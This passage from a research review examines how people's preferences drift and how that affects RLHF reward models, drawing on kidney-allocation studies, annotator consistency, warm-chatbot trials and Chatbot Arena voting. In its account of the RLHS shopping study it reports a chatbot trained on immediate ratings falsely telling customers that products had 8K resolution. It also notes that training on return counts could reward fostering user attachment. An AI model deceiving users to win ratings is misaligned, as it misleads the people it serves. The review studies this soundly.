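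Boerstler and colleagues point out that somebody who is indifferent between two patients can choose either one without being inconsistent. Close choices are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, so a developer who discards them as unreliable loses that information. Like the later study, the second of these studies showed its repeated comparisons twice per session, and it also gives no separate rate for disagreement within a session.

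### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues suspected that different people change in different ways. They split the 404 participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability, which measures how well the models from consecutive sessions agree. They used entropy to describe how many facts a participant relied on; it is zero if one fact decides everything and highest if all eight count equally.

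| Group | Participants | What changed over the sessions | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Entropy started low and fell | Relying more on the most important fact |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Entropy started higher and fell | Relying more on the most important fact |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Entropy stayed high | Little change, but complicated decisions that produce unstable answers |
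| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Entropy stayed highest, and the weights on the facts moved | Changing priorities, or more random answers |

Splitting at the median classes about half the participants as unstable, no matter how stable they all are. The two kinds of stability were also strongly correlated (0.65), as we would expect if the same noise changes both the repeated answers and the fitted models.

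The evidence for changing priorities in the least stable group is weaker than it appears. Keswani and colleagues report that a measure called model shift rose steeply over the sessions in that group, with a correlation of 0.74. But model shift adds up the squared changes in the weights from one session to the next, so it cannot fall. Fitting errors alone would make it rise, and faster for people who answer more randomly.

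The falling entropy in the two groups with stable answers is easier to believe, but it has at least two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and looked only at the fact they cared about most, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have started with unformed views and worked out through practice what mattered to them, which would favour their later answers. Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them, and those in the groups with stable answers tended to count more facts as relevant than their choices suggested. That fits tiredness slightly better, although people are often poor at describing how they decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't reveal the reason for a change and that developers should also ask people to explain their decisions.

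### How well models predicted unstable people

In the same study, Keswani and colleagues tested how instability affects models that learn from people's choices. They trained a Bradley-Terry neural network for each participant on 80% of that participant's answers and tested it on the other 20%. These networks' error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also fine-tuned a single GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everybody's answers. Its error rate was only 0.05 higher for the least stable group, but it predicted all four groups' answers less accurately than the individual networks did.

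These gaps don't show that preferences changed. If someone randomly departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual choice will get 20% of their answers wrong. Any drift would also affect training and test answers alike, because both came from the same sessions.

A stricter test was to train the network on one session and predict the later ones. When trained on the first, third or fourth session, the network made more errors on the least stable group as the number of queries since training grew. When it was trained on the second session, the increase just missed significance (p = 0.06). The increases were modest. A regression in the appendix implies that, after training on the first session, this group's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points over the next 240 queries.

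Part of the increase may be fatigue. A network trained on the fourth session can only be tested on the fifth, so the increase for that network happened within a single sitting of about 22 minutes. People are more likely to tire in that time than to change their views about kidneys. The appendix also complicates the link with instability, because after training on the second session, errors rose faster in the most stable group than in the least stable group.

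Keswani and colleagues tested the networks only forwards. Testing them backwards as well would help tell drift from noise. If preferences drift, a network trained on the last session should do worse on the first session than on the second-to-last. If people only become noisier, it should do better on the first session, when they were fresh.

The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the patients were invented. Doctors or people waiting for a kidney might answer more consistently, or find the choices harder. Even participants who completed all five sessions took only about eight days on average, too short for most life-changing events to occur. The study is therefore better evidence about noise than about drift over the life of a reward model, and it doesn't contradict the stability that PRISM-X found over two years. In practice, its results imply that giving recent choices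 more weight helps only if preferences have really changed.

### Labelling the same item twice

People are also inconsistent when they judge text, which is closer to what most RLHF labellers do. Abercrombie (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed language-processing research and found that papers rarely report intra-annotator agreement, which is a person's agreement with their own earlier labels. In experiments on four labelling tasks, people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

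A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to the situation of a reward model. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

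Noise of 20% would produce the remaining 32% without any change in preferences. Some mismatches may also be milder than reversals, because participants could answer "about the same". With only 75 judgments from ten people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference. This gives cleaner data but leaves out the close choices that Boerstler and colleagues consider most informative.

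These studies report their results in different ways, so the last column below shows each result as the chance that two answers by the same person differ. For the kidney studies, this conversion assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy. If some people's answers are noisier than others', the true figures are somewhat lower.

| Study | Reported result | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
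| Boerstler and colleagues, comparisons with near-total agreement | About 1% instability | 2% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, divisive comparisons | 10% to 14% instability | 18% to 24% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 6% to 20% instability | 11% to 32% |
| Abercrombie | About 25% inconsistent | 25% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% same side | 32% |

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes similar figures much more reassuringly. People rated pairs of AI answers on three five-point scales, then rated some of the pairs again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, which the paper calls high stability. The smallest possible change is one point, so at most 21% to 33% of the ratings changed. Small changes on a scale can still reverse a comparison if the two answers were close to begin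 with.

Repeated labels don't always differ at random. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then do it again months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Both readings followed much the same sequence of functions, but one started it a step later, a pattern that independent noise would not produce. The study had only one reader, and interpreting a myth is not the same as preferring an answer, but the result shows why researchers should look at which labels changed as well as how many.

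Practice is another source of systematic change. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people looked for techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long labelling job. The researchers measured how well people agreed with their own earlier labels and with one another. Noise lowers both kinds of agreement, so if people depart from their old labels but agree more with one another, they have probably learned something in common.

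### Answers with no preference behind them

The noise calculation assumes that people lean one way or the other, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no such leaning. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s about non-attitudes, which are answers people give to questions on which they have no opinion. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. With a pure non-attitude, each choice is a coin toss, so two answers disagree half the time. The formula for $r$ then divides by zero, which makes sense because there is no leaning to reverse.

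Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in the original PRISM data in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of the 136 pairs, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based these judgments largely on the content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting. They classified only pairs with inconsistent scores, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

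A second dataset, PluriHarms, suggests that inconsistency can bias an average as well as make it noisier. People rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is not symmetric, so collecting more ratings won't cancel it out.

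But the scale could explain part of this. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have much less room to be inconsistent than people who use the middle of the scale. Removing inconsistent people would then remove those with more permissive views, whether or not those views were genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

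### Graders who revise their criteria

Some people change their standards while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool for evaluating language models. Most evaluated a model that picked out the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs good or bad and chose written criteria for an automatic grader.

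The researchers found that participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They call the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, but the tool didn't let them until they started a new round. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which *most* of the items were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model should be allowed to take names from hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

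The study shows that people can change their standards within a session, so we can't assume that disagreement within a session is only noise. If Ana changes her criteria after 20 comparisons, her first 20 answers follow a rule she has abandoned. Subtracting all the disagreement among her answers in that session as noise would hide the change. The study had nine participants and no count of how many grades changed, so we can't estimate from it how common such changes are among paid labellers.

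Agreement between repeated answers can be misleading too. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad. Repeating the question would have made this person's preference look stable.

A developer could check for early changes by repeating some of the first comparisons in the middle of a session and again at the end. If the middle and final answers agree with each other but not with the first ones, people have probably settled on a standard after a warm-up. Discarding the warm-up answers would then remove most of the problem. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study similarly suggested that the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

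It is less clear whether the new standard would carry over to other outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that experts and lay users refined their criteria after seeing outputs, but it raises the question of whether the criteria had really drifted or people were reacting to quirks of the particular outputs they saw. If one model keeps making mistakes with hashtags, its graders will develop a rule about hashtags, which may be useless for judging the next model. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to grade outputs from different models and then giving everyone the same new set. If the groups graded the new set differently, the earlier outputs must have influenced their standards.

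## Controlled experiments: what makes preferences change

Asking people the same question again can show that their answers changed, but seldom why. To find the cause, researchers can randomly assign some people to have an experience and others not to. Noise affects both groups alike, so if their later preferences differ by more than chance would produce, the experience caused the difference. Experiments have tested the effects of using AI, making a choice, knowing outcomes and changing the wording of the question. These causes have very different consequences for rankings already collected.

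### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one next time. In two of their experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The final analysis covers 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to another participant.

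Right after the chat, everyone chose a partner for the next time they had something emotional to discuss. In the AI group, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% in the human group. The effect was significant both for people who had originally wanted an AI and for those who had wanted a human.

Shi and colleagues emphasise the shift towards AI, but most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people becoming less likely to want an AI after talking to a human. The group sizes imply that 67.7% of the AI group had wanted an AI before the chat, so the share rose by only about 2 points. In the human group, it fell by about 17 points, from 62.2% to 45.5%. These changes are rough estimates because the human option was "another participant" in the first question and "a human stranger" in the second. The experiment also had no group that talked to nobody.

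People's beliefs changed too. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. After talking to a stranger, they rated humans 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected to. So the participants may have wanted a kind listener who wouldn't judge them all along, and learned more about where to find one. If so, their first choice was a guess about a partner they had not yet tried, like Ana's first opinion of the brining recipe.

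The researchers asked about the next partner within minutes of the chat. They acknowledge that the effect could be temporary, and they followed up with a longer study.

### A month of daily conversations

In the longer study, run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a human.

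| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The personal group's preference for AI rose 12.8 points more than the non-personal group's. Everyone used ChatGPT daily, so this difference comes from what they talked about. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show what a month of AI use does in itself. The non-personal group's preference stayed flat, which suggests that using a chatbot for non-personal things does little to make people confide in one.

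The table also shows that the groups differed before the first conversation, when 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI for personal issues, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap is more than three standard errors, which random assignment would rarely produce. Dropout is a likely reason, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and people who disliked telling a chatbot about their private lives had good reason to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference, and the effect remained large, but the people who stayed may have differed in other ways too. Nobody checked after day 28 whether the new preference lasted.

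In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and confiding, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. They randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to use one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Almost all the measures below run from 0 to 100.

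After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. The warm versions still rated higher on average, but a reward function also has to get the size of the gap right, because developers trade one quality against another. Suppose making a model warmer also makes it slower, and the slowness lowers engagement by 7 points in every session. The change would then produce a net gain of 4 points in first-session ratings but a net loss of 3 by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings typical of AI training overestimate how much people will like a warm manner in the long run.

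People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this didn't change significantly over the month. The researchers also randomised whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations, and this memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found it. That is a little surprising, given the growing wish for tailored guidance in PRISM-X.

Liking something and wanting more of it usually go together, but psychologists have found that they can diverge, most drastically in addiction. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, people reported 6 points more sadness with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones, even as people found those less appealing. At the end,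 people who had talked to a warm version also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher.

I would not make too much of the upward trend, if it were my

 only evidence, because most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. The study's payments were ending as well. The difference between warm and cold versions is more convincing, since both groups were losing the same things.

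Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends, and 23.0% came to want the AI more while liking it less. This figure alone shows little, because about a quarter of people could land in that group by chance if nobody's feelings had really changed and the trends reflected only noise. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the AI is better evidence. The warm versions increased the share of people in the group by about 4 percentage points (p = 0.025).

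A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session each. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version of the AI were not detectably keener on AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one (a difference of 1.3 points, p = 0.51). A month of conversations did have a detectable effect in the first trial, but the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials, so the contrast is only suggestive.

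When liking and wanting separate, which one a reward model learns depends on the data developers collect. People's ratings of conversations will show the declining appeal, but counts of how often they come back may reflect the growing attachment. A system trained on those counts would be rewarded for strengthening that attachment.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

Every comparison a labeller makes is also a choice, and psychologists have long suspected that choosing changes preferences. Brehm introduced the standard experiment in 1956. People rank a set of goods, choose between two of them, and then rank the set again. The chosen item tends to move up and the rejected one down, which psychologists call spreading. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up, and ease the discomfort by thinking less of it.

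In 2010, Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this design produces spreading even if nobody's preferences change, as long as rankings measure preferences imperfectly and choices partly follow preferences.

The chosen item can gain on the rejected one even when no one changes their mind. Suppose everyone ranks item A 7th and item B 9th, so A leads by two places. Three quarters of them actually prefer A by three places, and the rest actually prefer B by three places but ranked it too low by accident. Everyone then chooses the item they prefer and ranks the items again, this time accurately. Among those who chose A, its lead grows from 2 to 3, a spread of 1. Among those who chose B, B goes from two places behind to three ahead, a spread of 5. The average spread is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5, or 2 places.

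Adding a control group that ranks twice without choosing doesn't help if the researchers drop people who chose the lower-ranked item, as they often did. In the example, A's average lead grows by 1 place among the remaining choosers. In the control group, which still includes the people who really prefer B, it falls by half a place, from 2 to 1.5. The 1.5-place gap between these changes looks like an effect of choosing, but it comes entirely from dropping people.

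Chen and Risen then had participants make their choice after both rankings. Spreading still appeared between the two rankings, even though the choice came too late to have caused it. A developer who asks labellers to rank answers again, and sorts the answers by which ones the labellers chose in between, could likewise mistake this spreading for an effect of the choice.

Choosing still changed preferences in later experiments that corrected this fault. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication explained it. One way to correct the fault is to have people choose blind, so that their existing preferences cannot guide the choice. In *Do Decisions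 Shape Preference?*, participants rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, and their ratings still changed.

How long the change lasts is less clear. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that, after allowing for earlier preferences, hypothetical choices between holidays still affected ratings two and a half to three years later. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reviews older experiments whose results conflict even over much shorter times. In one, the change in ratings of books held steady for half an hour, while in another, about jobs, the change had disappeared after 90 minutes.

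Most labellers see a given pair of answers once, so any change in preference that follows the choice comes too late to affect that label. The effect would matter more if it spread from the chosen answer to its features. A labeller who happened to pick a few bulleted answers early on might develop a taste for bullets, and even a modest effect could add up over the thousands of pairs a paid labeller may judge. None of these experiments tests that, and people may feel less need to justify a choice between two chatbot answers to a stranger's question than between two holidays. If the first picks were matters of chance, the acquired tastes would mostly cancel out across a large workforce, but not in a reward model fitted to one person.

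Choosing could also make labellers look more consistent than they were. Suppose a labeller has no preference between two answers, and picking one raises its reward by 0.5 relative to the other. Under Bradley-Terry, she will pick it again 62% of the time instead of 50%. Repeating the question would then understate the noise in her first choice.

### Learning how a choice turned out

Rankings can also go wrong because people give them too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with a chatbot's help. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

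The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two models, one trained on feedback given at the end of the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next.

| Model trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

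Before the outcome, people rated the two models almost the same. Afterwards, they rated the model trained on hindsight feedback more than a point higher. In examples from Liang and colleagues, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that products had 8K resolution when they didn't, and customers were happy until they found out.

Everyone rated first without the outcome and then with it, so the researchers did not randomise hindsight itself. Being asked twice might have changed the ratings. This is unlikely, because the second group went through the same steps and its average rating hardly moved.

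The experimenters gave the customers fixed requirements, so the fall of 1.09 points reflects new knowledge rather than a change in what they were supposed to want. Developers who collect rankings more often to stay current would get the same mistaken answer every year if they asked new customers the same question at the same point in the conversation. The developers would need to ask later, or show people the likely outcome first.

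This evidence is a limited guide to ordinary RLHF. A larger language model acting as the customer gave the feedback that trained both models, and people took part only in the final test. They shopped in a single session and read about a disappointing television instead of owning one. But the evidence is much stronger than that from the eight-person study of delayed ratings by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, and it supports the same conclusion.

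### Changing the question

A different question can also produce a different ranking, as the InstructGPT team's instructions illustrated. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to produce such changes. They first taught every participant the same reward function for a simple driving game, in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants then compared short clips of a vehicle's route.

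Someone can apply that reward function to a clip in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned in the clip, as Christiano and colleagues assumed people do, or they can judge how far the driving fell short of the best possible, which the researchers call regret.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In the first clip it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin, for −2 points. In the second it drives three moves straight towards the goal, for −3. The first clip is better by 1 point. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 5, or 45. After the first clip the vehicle is eight moves away and can finish with at most 40, while after the second it can still reach 45, so the second clip is better by 5 when judged by regret. Under Bradley-Terry, if two people have this same reward function, one who adds up points would choose the first clip 73% of the time,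 and one who judges by regret would choose it less than 1% of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one rule or the other, with random assignment and a control group each time:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved towards adding up points? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
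| Taught people the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary labelling. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other participants answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes shifted choices significantly towards judging paths by their total points (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had little effect, perhaps because people in the control groups already judged more by regret than by points.

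Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked 10 people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this wording would make people consider where the vehicle ended up, including the effect of luck. Instead, their choices moved significantly towards regret.

These groups are very small. The tests also compare individual choices, but each person made dozens of them, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. So the p-values probably make the smaller effects look more certain than they are. The large effects of teaching people a rule are easier to trust.

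The reworded questions may simply ask about different things, and people may have answered each one correctly. That seems right to me for "immediate outcomes", but in a dataset that records only the winner of each comparison, any change in answers caused by the new question would still look like a change in preferences. A developer who has changed the question should therefore give the old one to a random half of the labellers before concluding that they want something new.

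We can't assume these effects would be the same size in chatbots. The rules the researchers compared are largely equivalent for a single answer, because there are no later moves to consider. They would differ again in long conversations, where an answer can please the user now and leave them worse off later.

### From experimental causes to ordinary drift

The best-supported of these results concern knowledge and wording. People changed their verdict after learning how a purchase turned out, and changed their choices after learning a different way to judge a clip, while the goals the experimenters had given them stayed the same. Evidence that experience changes what people want is weaker. The best candidate is growing attachment to a warm chatbot, but some participants may just have discovered that they enjoyed such conversations.

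These experiments don't measure how fast preferences drift in everyday life, because the experimenters chose how much people were exposed to each cause. To estimate drift, we would also need to know how many people are normally exposed to the cause and how long its effect lasts. For example, daily use of language models rose by 27 percentage points among PRISM-X participants between 2023 and 2025. Suppose all the new daily users had personal conversations with the models, with the same lasting effect that Shi and colleagues measured for one month of such conversations. The share of people who would take personal issues to an AI would then rise by 0.27 × 12.8, or about 3.5 points. The true figure could be much lower, since many people use AI only for work, or higher, since two years of conversations might have a larger effect than one month.

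Experimenters also can't randomly assign many ordinary causes of preference change, such as having a baby, starting a new job or growing ten years older. None of the AI experiments had people rank the same two answers before and after months of using an assistant. Researchers could do this by randomly delaying some people's access to a new assistant, then asking both groups to repeat their old comparisons with the original wording.

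## Records of systems in use

Logs of public services record the ordinary use that experiments leave out, and some cover hundreds of thousands of people over several years. In most logs, though, the system, its users and their questions all change at once, so researchers need something that stayed fixed as a basis for comparison.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models, then vote for one answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the site's public voting log to test whether verdicts on the same models changed between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only votes on models with fixed versions, either dated releases that vendors publish as unchanging or models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

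### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself at other dates, by fitting

$$ P(\text{both are bad}) \;=\; \alpha_p+\beta\,t $$

where $\alpha_p$ is a separate starting level for each pair $p$ and $t$ is the number of months since May 2023. The estimate of $\beta$ was 1.71 percentage points a month, and 1.91 for 2024 alone. That is a fast rise for a verdict that visitors gave 17.1% of the time on average.

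Most pairs contribute only a short stretch to this trend. Visitors cast most of the votes (92%) in 2024, and the median vote is on a pair with a record of about two months. For the few pairs with records of at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. A simpler check uses the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The early and late votes were about five months apart on average.

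Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a lot. Based on the votes, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved, so a model that stayed the same seemed to get worse.

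### Harder prompts, or stricter people

Visitors wrote new prompts each time, so the same models gave different answers. If people had started to ask harder questions, the models would have failed more often even if nobody had become stricter. The log doesn't include the text of the prompts, but it gives their language, whether they involved code or maths, and seven tags for difficulty, which one language model assigned by the same criteria throughout. Controlling for these features reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. For easy English prompts without follow-up questions, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

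This is good evidence against the harder-prompts explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The measured features of the prompts and conversations explained only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so they may leave out much of what makes a prompt hard. Chen and colleagues calculate that if unmeasured features mattered as much as the measured ones, all the features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation to account for the whole trend. Prompts that many people had submitted would provide a more convincing test. The rise for those was similar, at 1.61 points, but there were so few votes that the true rise could have been zero.

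The vendors could also have changed how they served the same models, for instance by adding a limit on answer length. But among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the share of "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month. The share also rose in the periods between changes to the website, so those changes don't explain the rise either.

The remaining alternative is that stricter people joined the site. To test this, Chen and colleagues tracked voters using identifiers based on their internet addresses. Among the 24,508 identifiers with votes at least a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. It rose by 2.30 points a month when they compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair of models. Newcomers were stricter too, as the chance that a person's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival.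 The change therefore seems to have affected both returning visitors and newcomers. However, one identifier may cover several people, because a household or an office can share an internet address.

Visitors did not vote more harshly just after seeing a strong model, which suggests that standards rose gradually. But the votes can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting mistakes.

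### Why comparisons can survive a change in standards

The table gives the average change per month, in percentage points, for the same pairs of models.

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the wins | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Visitors became less likely to choose a winner. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the log, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. When visitors did choose a winner in those months, they picked the stronger model about as often as before. It won 66.5% of these votes on average, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69 under Bradley-Terry. The 95% confidence interval for the change in this share is −1.9 to +1.9 points, so the gap could have changed by at most about 0.09.

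The evidence for stability is weaker for 2023. The stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, then settled 4 to 6 points below it. Few people voted in those early months, and they judged a small set of models, so the fall is hard to interpret.

We can reproduce the 2024 pattern by adding a third option, "neither", to the Plackett-Luce model and ignoring ties. If the two answers have rewards $a$ and $b$, and the visitor's standard is $r$, then

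$$ P(\text{neither})=\frac{e^{r}}{e^{a}+e^{b}+e^{r}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{A wins, if either does})=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} $$

Raising $r$ by 0.5 would increase the share of rejections from 15.5% to about 23%, as in the 14 pairs. A's share of the wins would stay the same because the second formula doesn't contain $r$. This happens when Ana becomes harder to please and marks both recipes down equally.

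The website Chatbot Arena asks visitors only which answer is better because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same grading standard, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*. Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so a shared rise in standards cancels out, just as a difference in strictness between two visitors does. A reward model fitted only to comparisons could therefore remain accurate after such a rise.

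Absolute ratings have no such protection. If 80% of users gave an answer a thumbs-up before $r$ rose by 0.5, only 71% would do so afterwards. A reward model trained on the old ratings would overestimate how many people find the answer acceptable. This matters if the developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as showing only answers that the model predicts at least 75% of people will like.

Absolute ratings from different years can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose a developer collected ratings of long answers in 2023 and of equally good short answers in 2024. With the figures above, the long answers would have an approval rate of 80% and the short ones 71%. The reward model would learn that people prefer long answers, even though the rates differ only because people had become stricter by 2024.

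A change in standards can still affect rewards learned from comparisons if the developer counts "both are bad" as half a win for each answer. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, but the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%. If every other vote counts as half a win, the model's score falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks by about a fifth. Leaving out the undecided votes would avoid this.

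Chen and colleagues also tested a correction for absolute verdicts. For each of 18 models with enough votes, they used pairs that didn't include that model to estimate the monthly change, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same by asking people to rate some unchanged answers in every round. The correction would also remove a trend caused by harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that standards rose. If users now need better answers, the developer should keep the uncorrected figure as well.

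### Changes that an average can hide

An average can stay flat while preferences on different kinds of questions change. The stronger model's share of decisive votes could have risen from 62% to 72% on coding questions and fallen from 71% to 61% on personal questions. If each kind drew half the votes, the overall share would stay at 66.5%, but a reward model trained on the old comparisons would be out of date for both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out in this way.

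Opposite changes in individual people's preferences can also cancel out. Even a change that everyone shared might not appear, because "stronger" here means winning more often over the whole period. For example, if people came to care more about warmth, the stronger model's share would change only if stronger models were warmer or colder than weaker ones.

Without the text, researchers can't tell from this log whether people changed their minds about apologies or bullet points. The log includes the length of each answer, so they could test whether the taste for long answers changed. But the results would describe people who enjoy comparing chatbots, whose standards may rise faster than other people's.

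### Six years of film ratings

Netflix released a much longer record for a contest to improve its film recommendations. It contains more than 100 million dated ratings of one to five stars, made between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) found that the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6 in early 2004. The arrival of new customers couldn't explain the jump, because people who had been rating films since before 2003 also began giving higher ratings.

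To look for the cause, Koren used a model that predicts customer $u$'s rating of film $i$ at time $t$. In simplified form, it is

$$ \hat r_{ui}(t)\;=\;\mu+b_i(t)+b_u(t)+q_i\cdot p_u(t) $$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far above or below average people rate the film, and $b_u$ is how far above or below average the customer rates films. The last term measures how well the film's features $q_i$ match the customer's tastes $p_u$. For example, if the overall average is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above it and Joe usually rates films 0.3 below it, the model predicts 3.9 before the last term is added. If Joe becomes stricter, $b_u$ falls, while a change in his tastes alters $p_u$.

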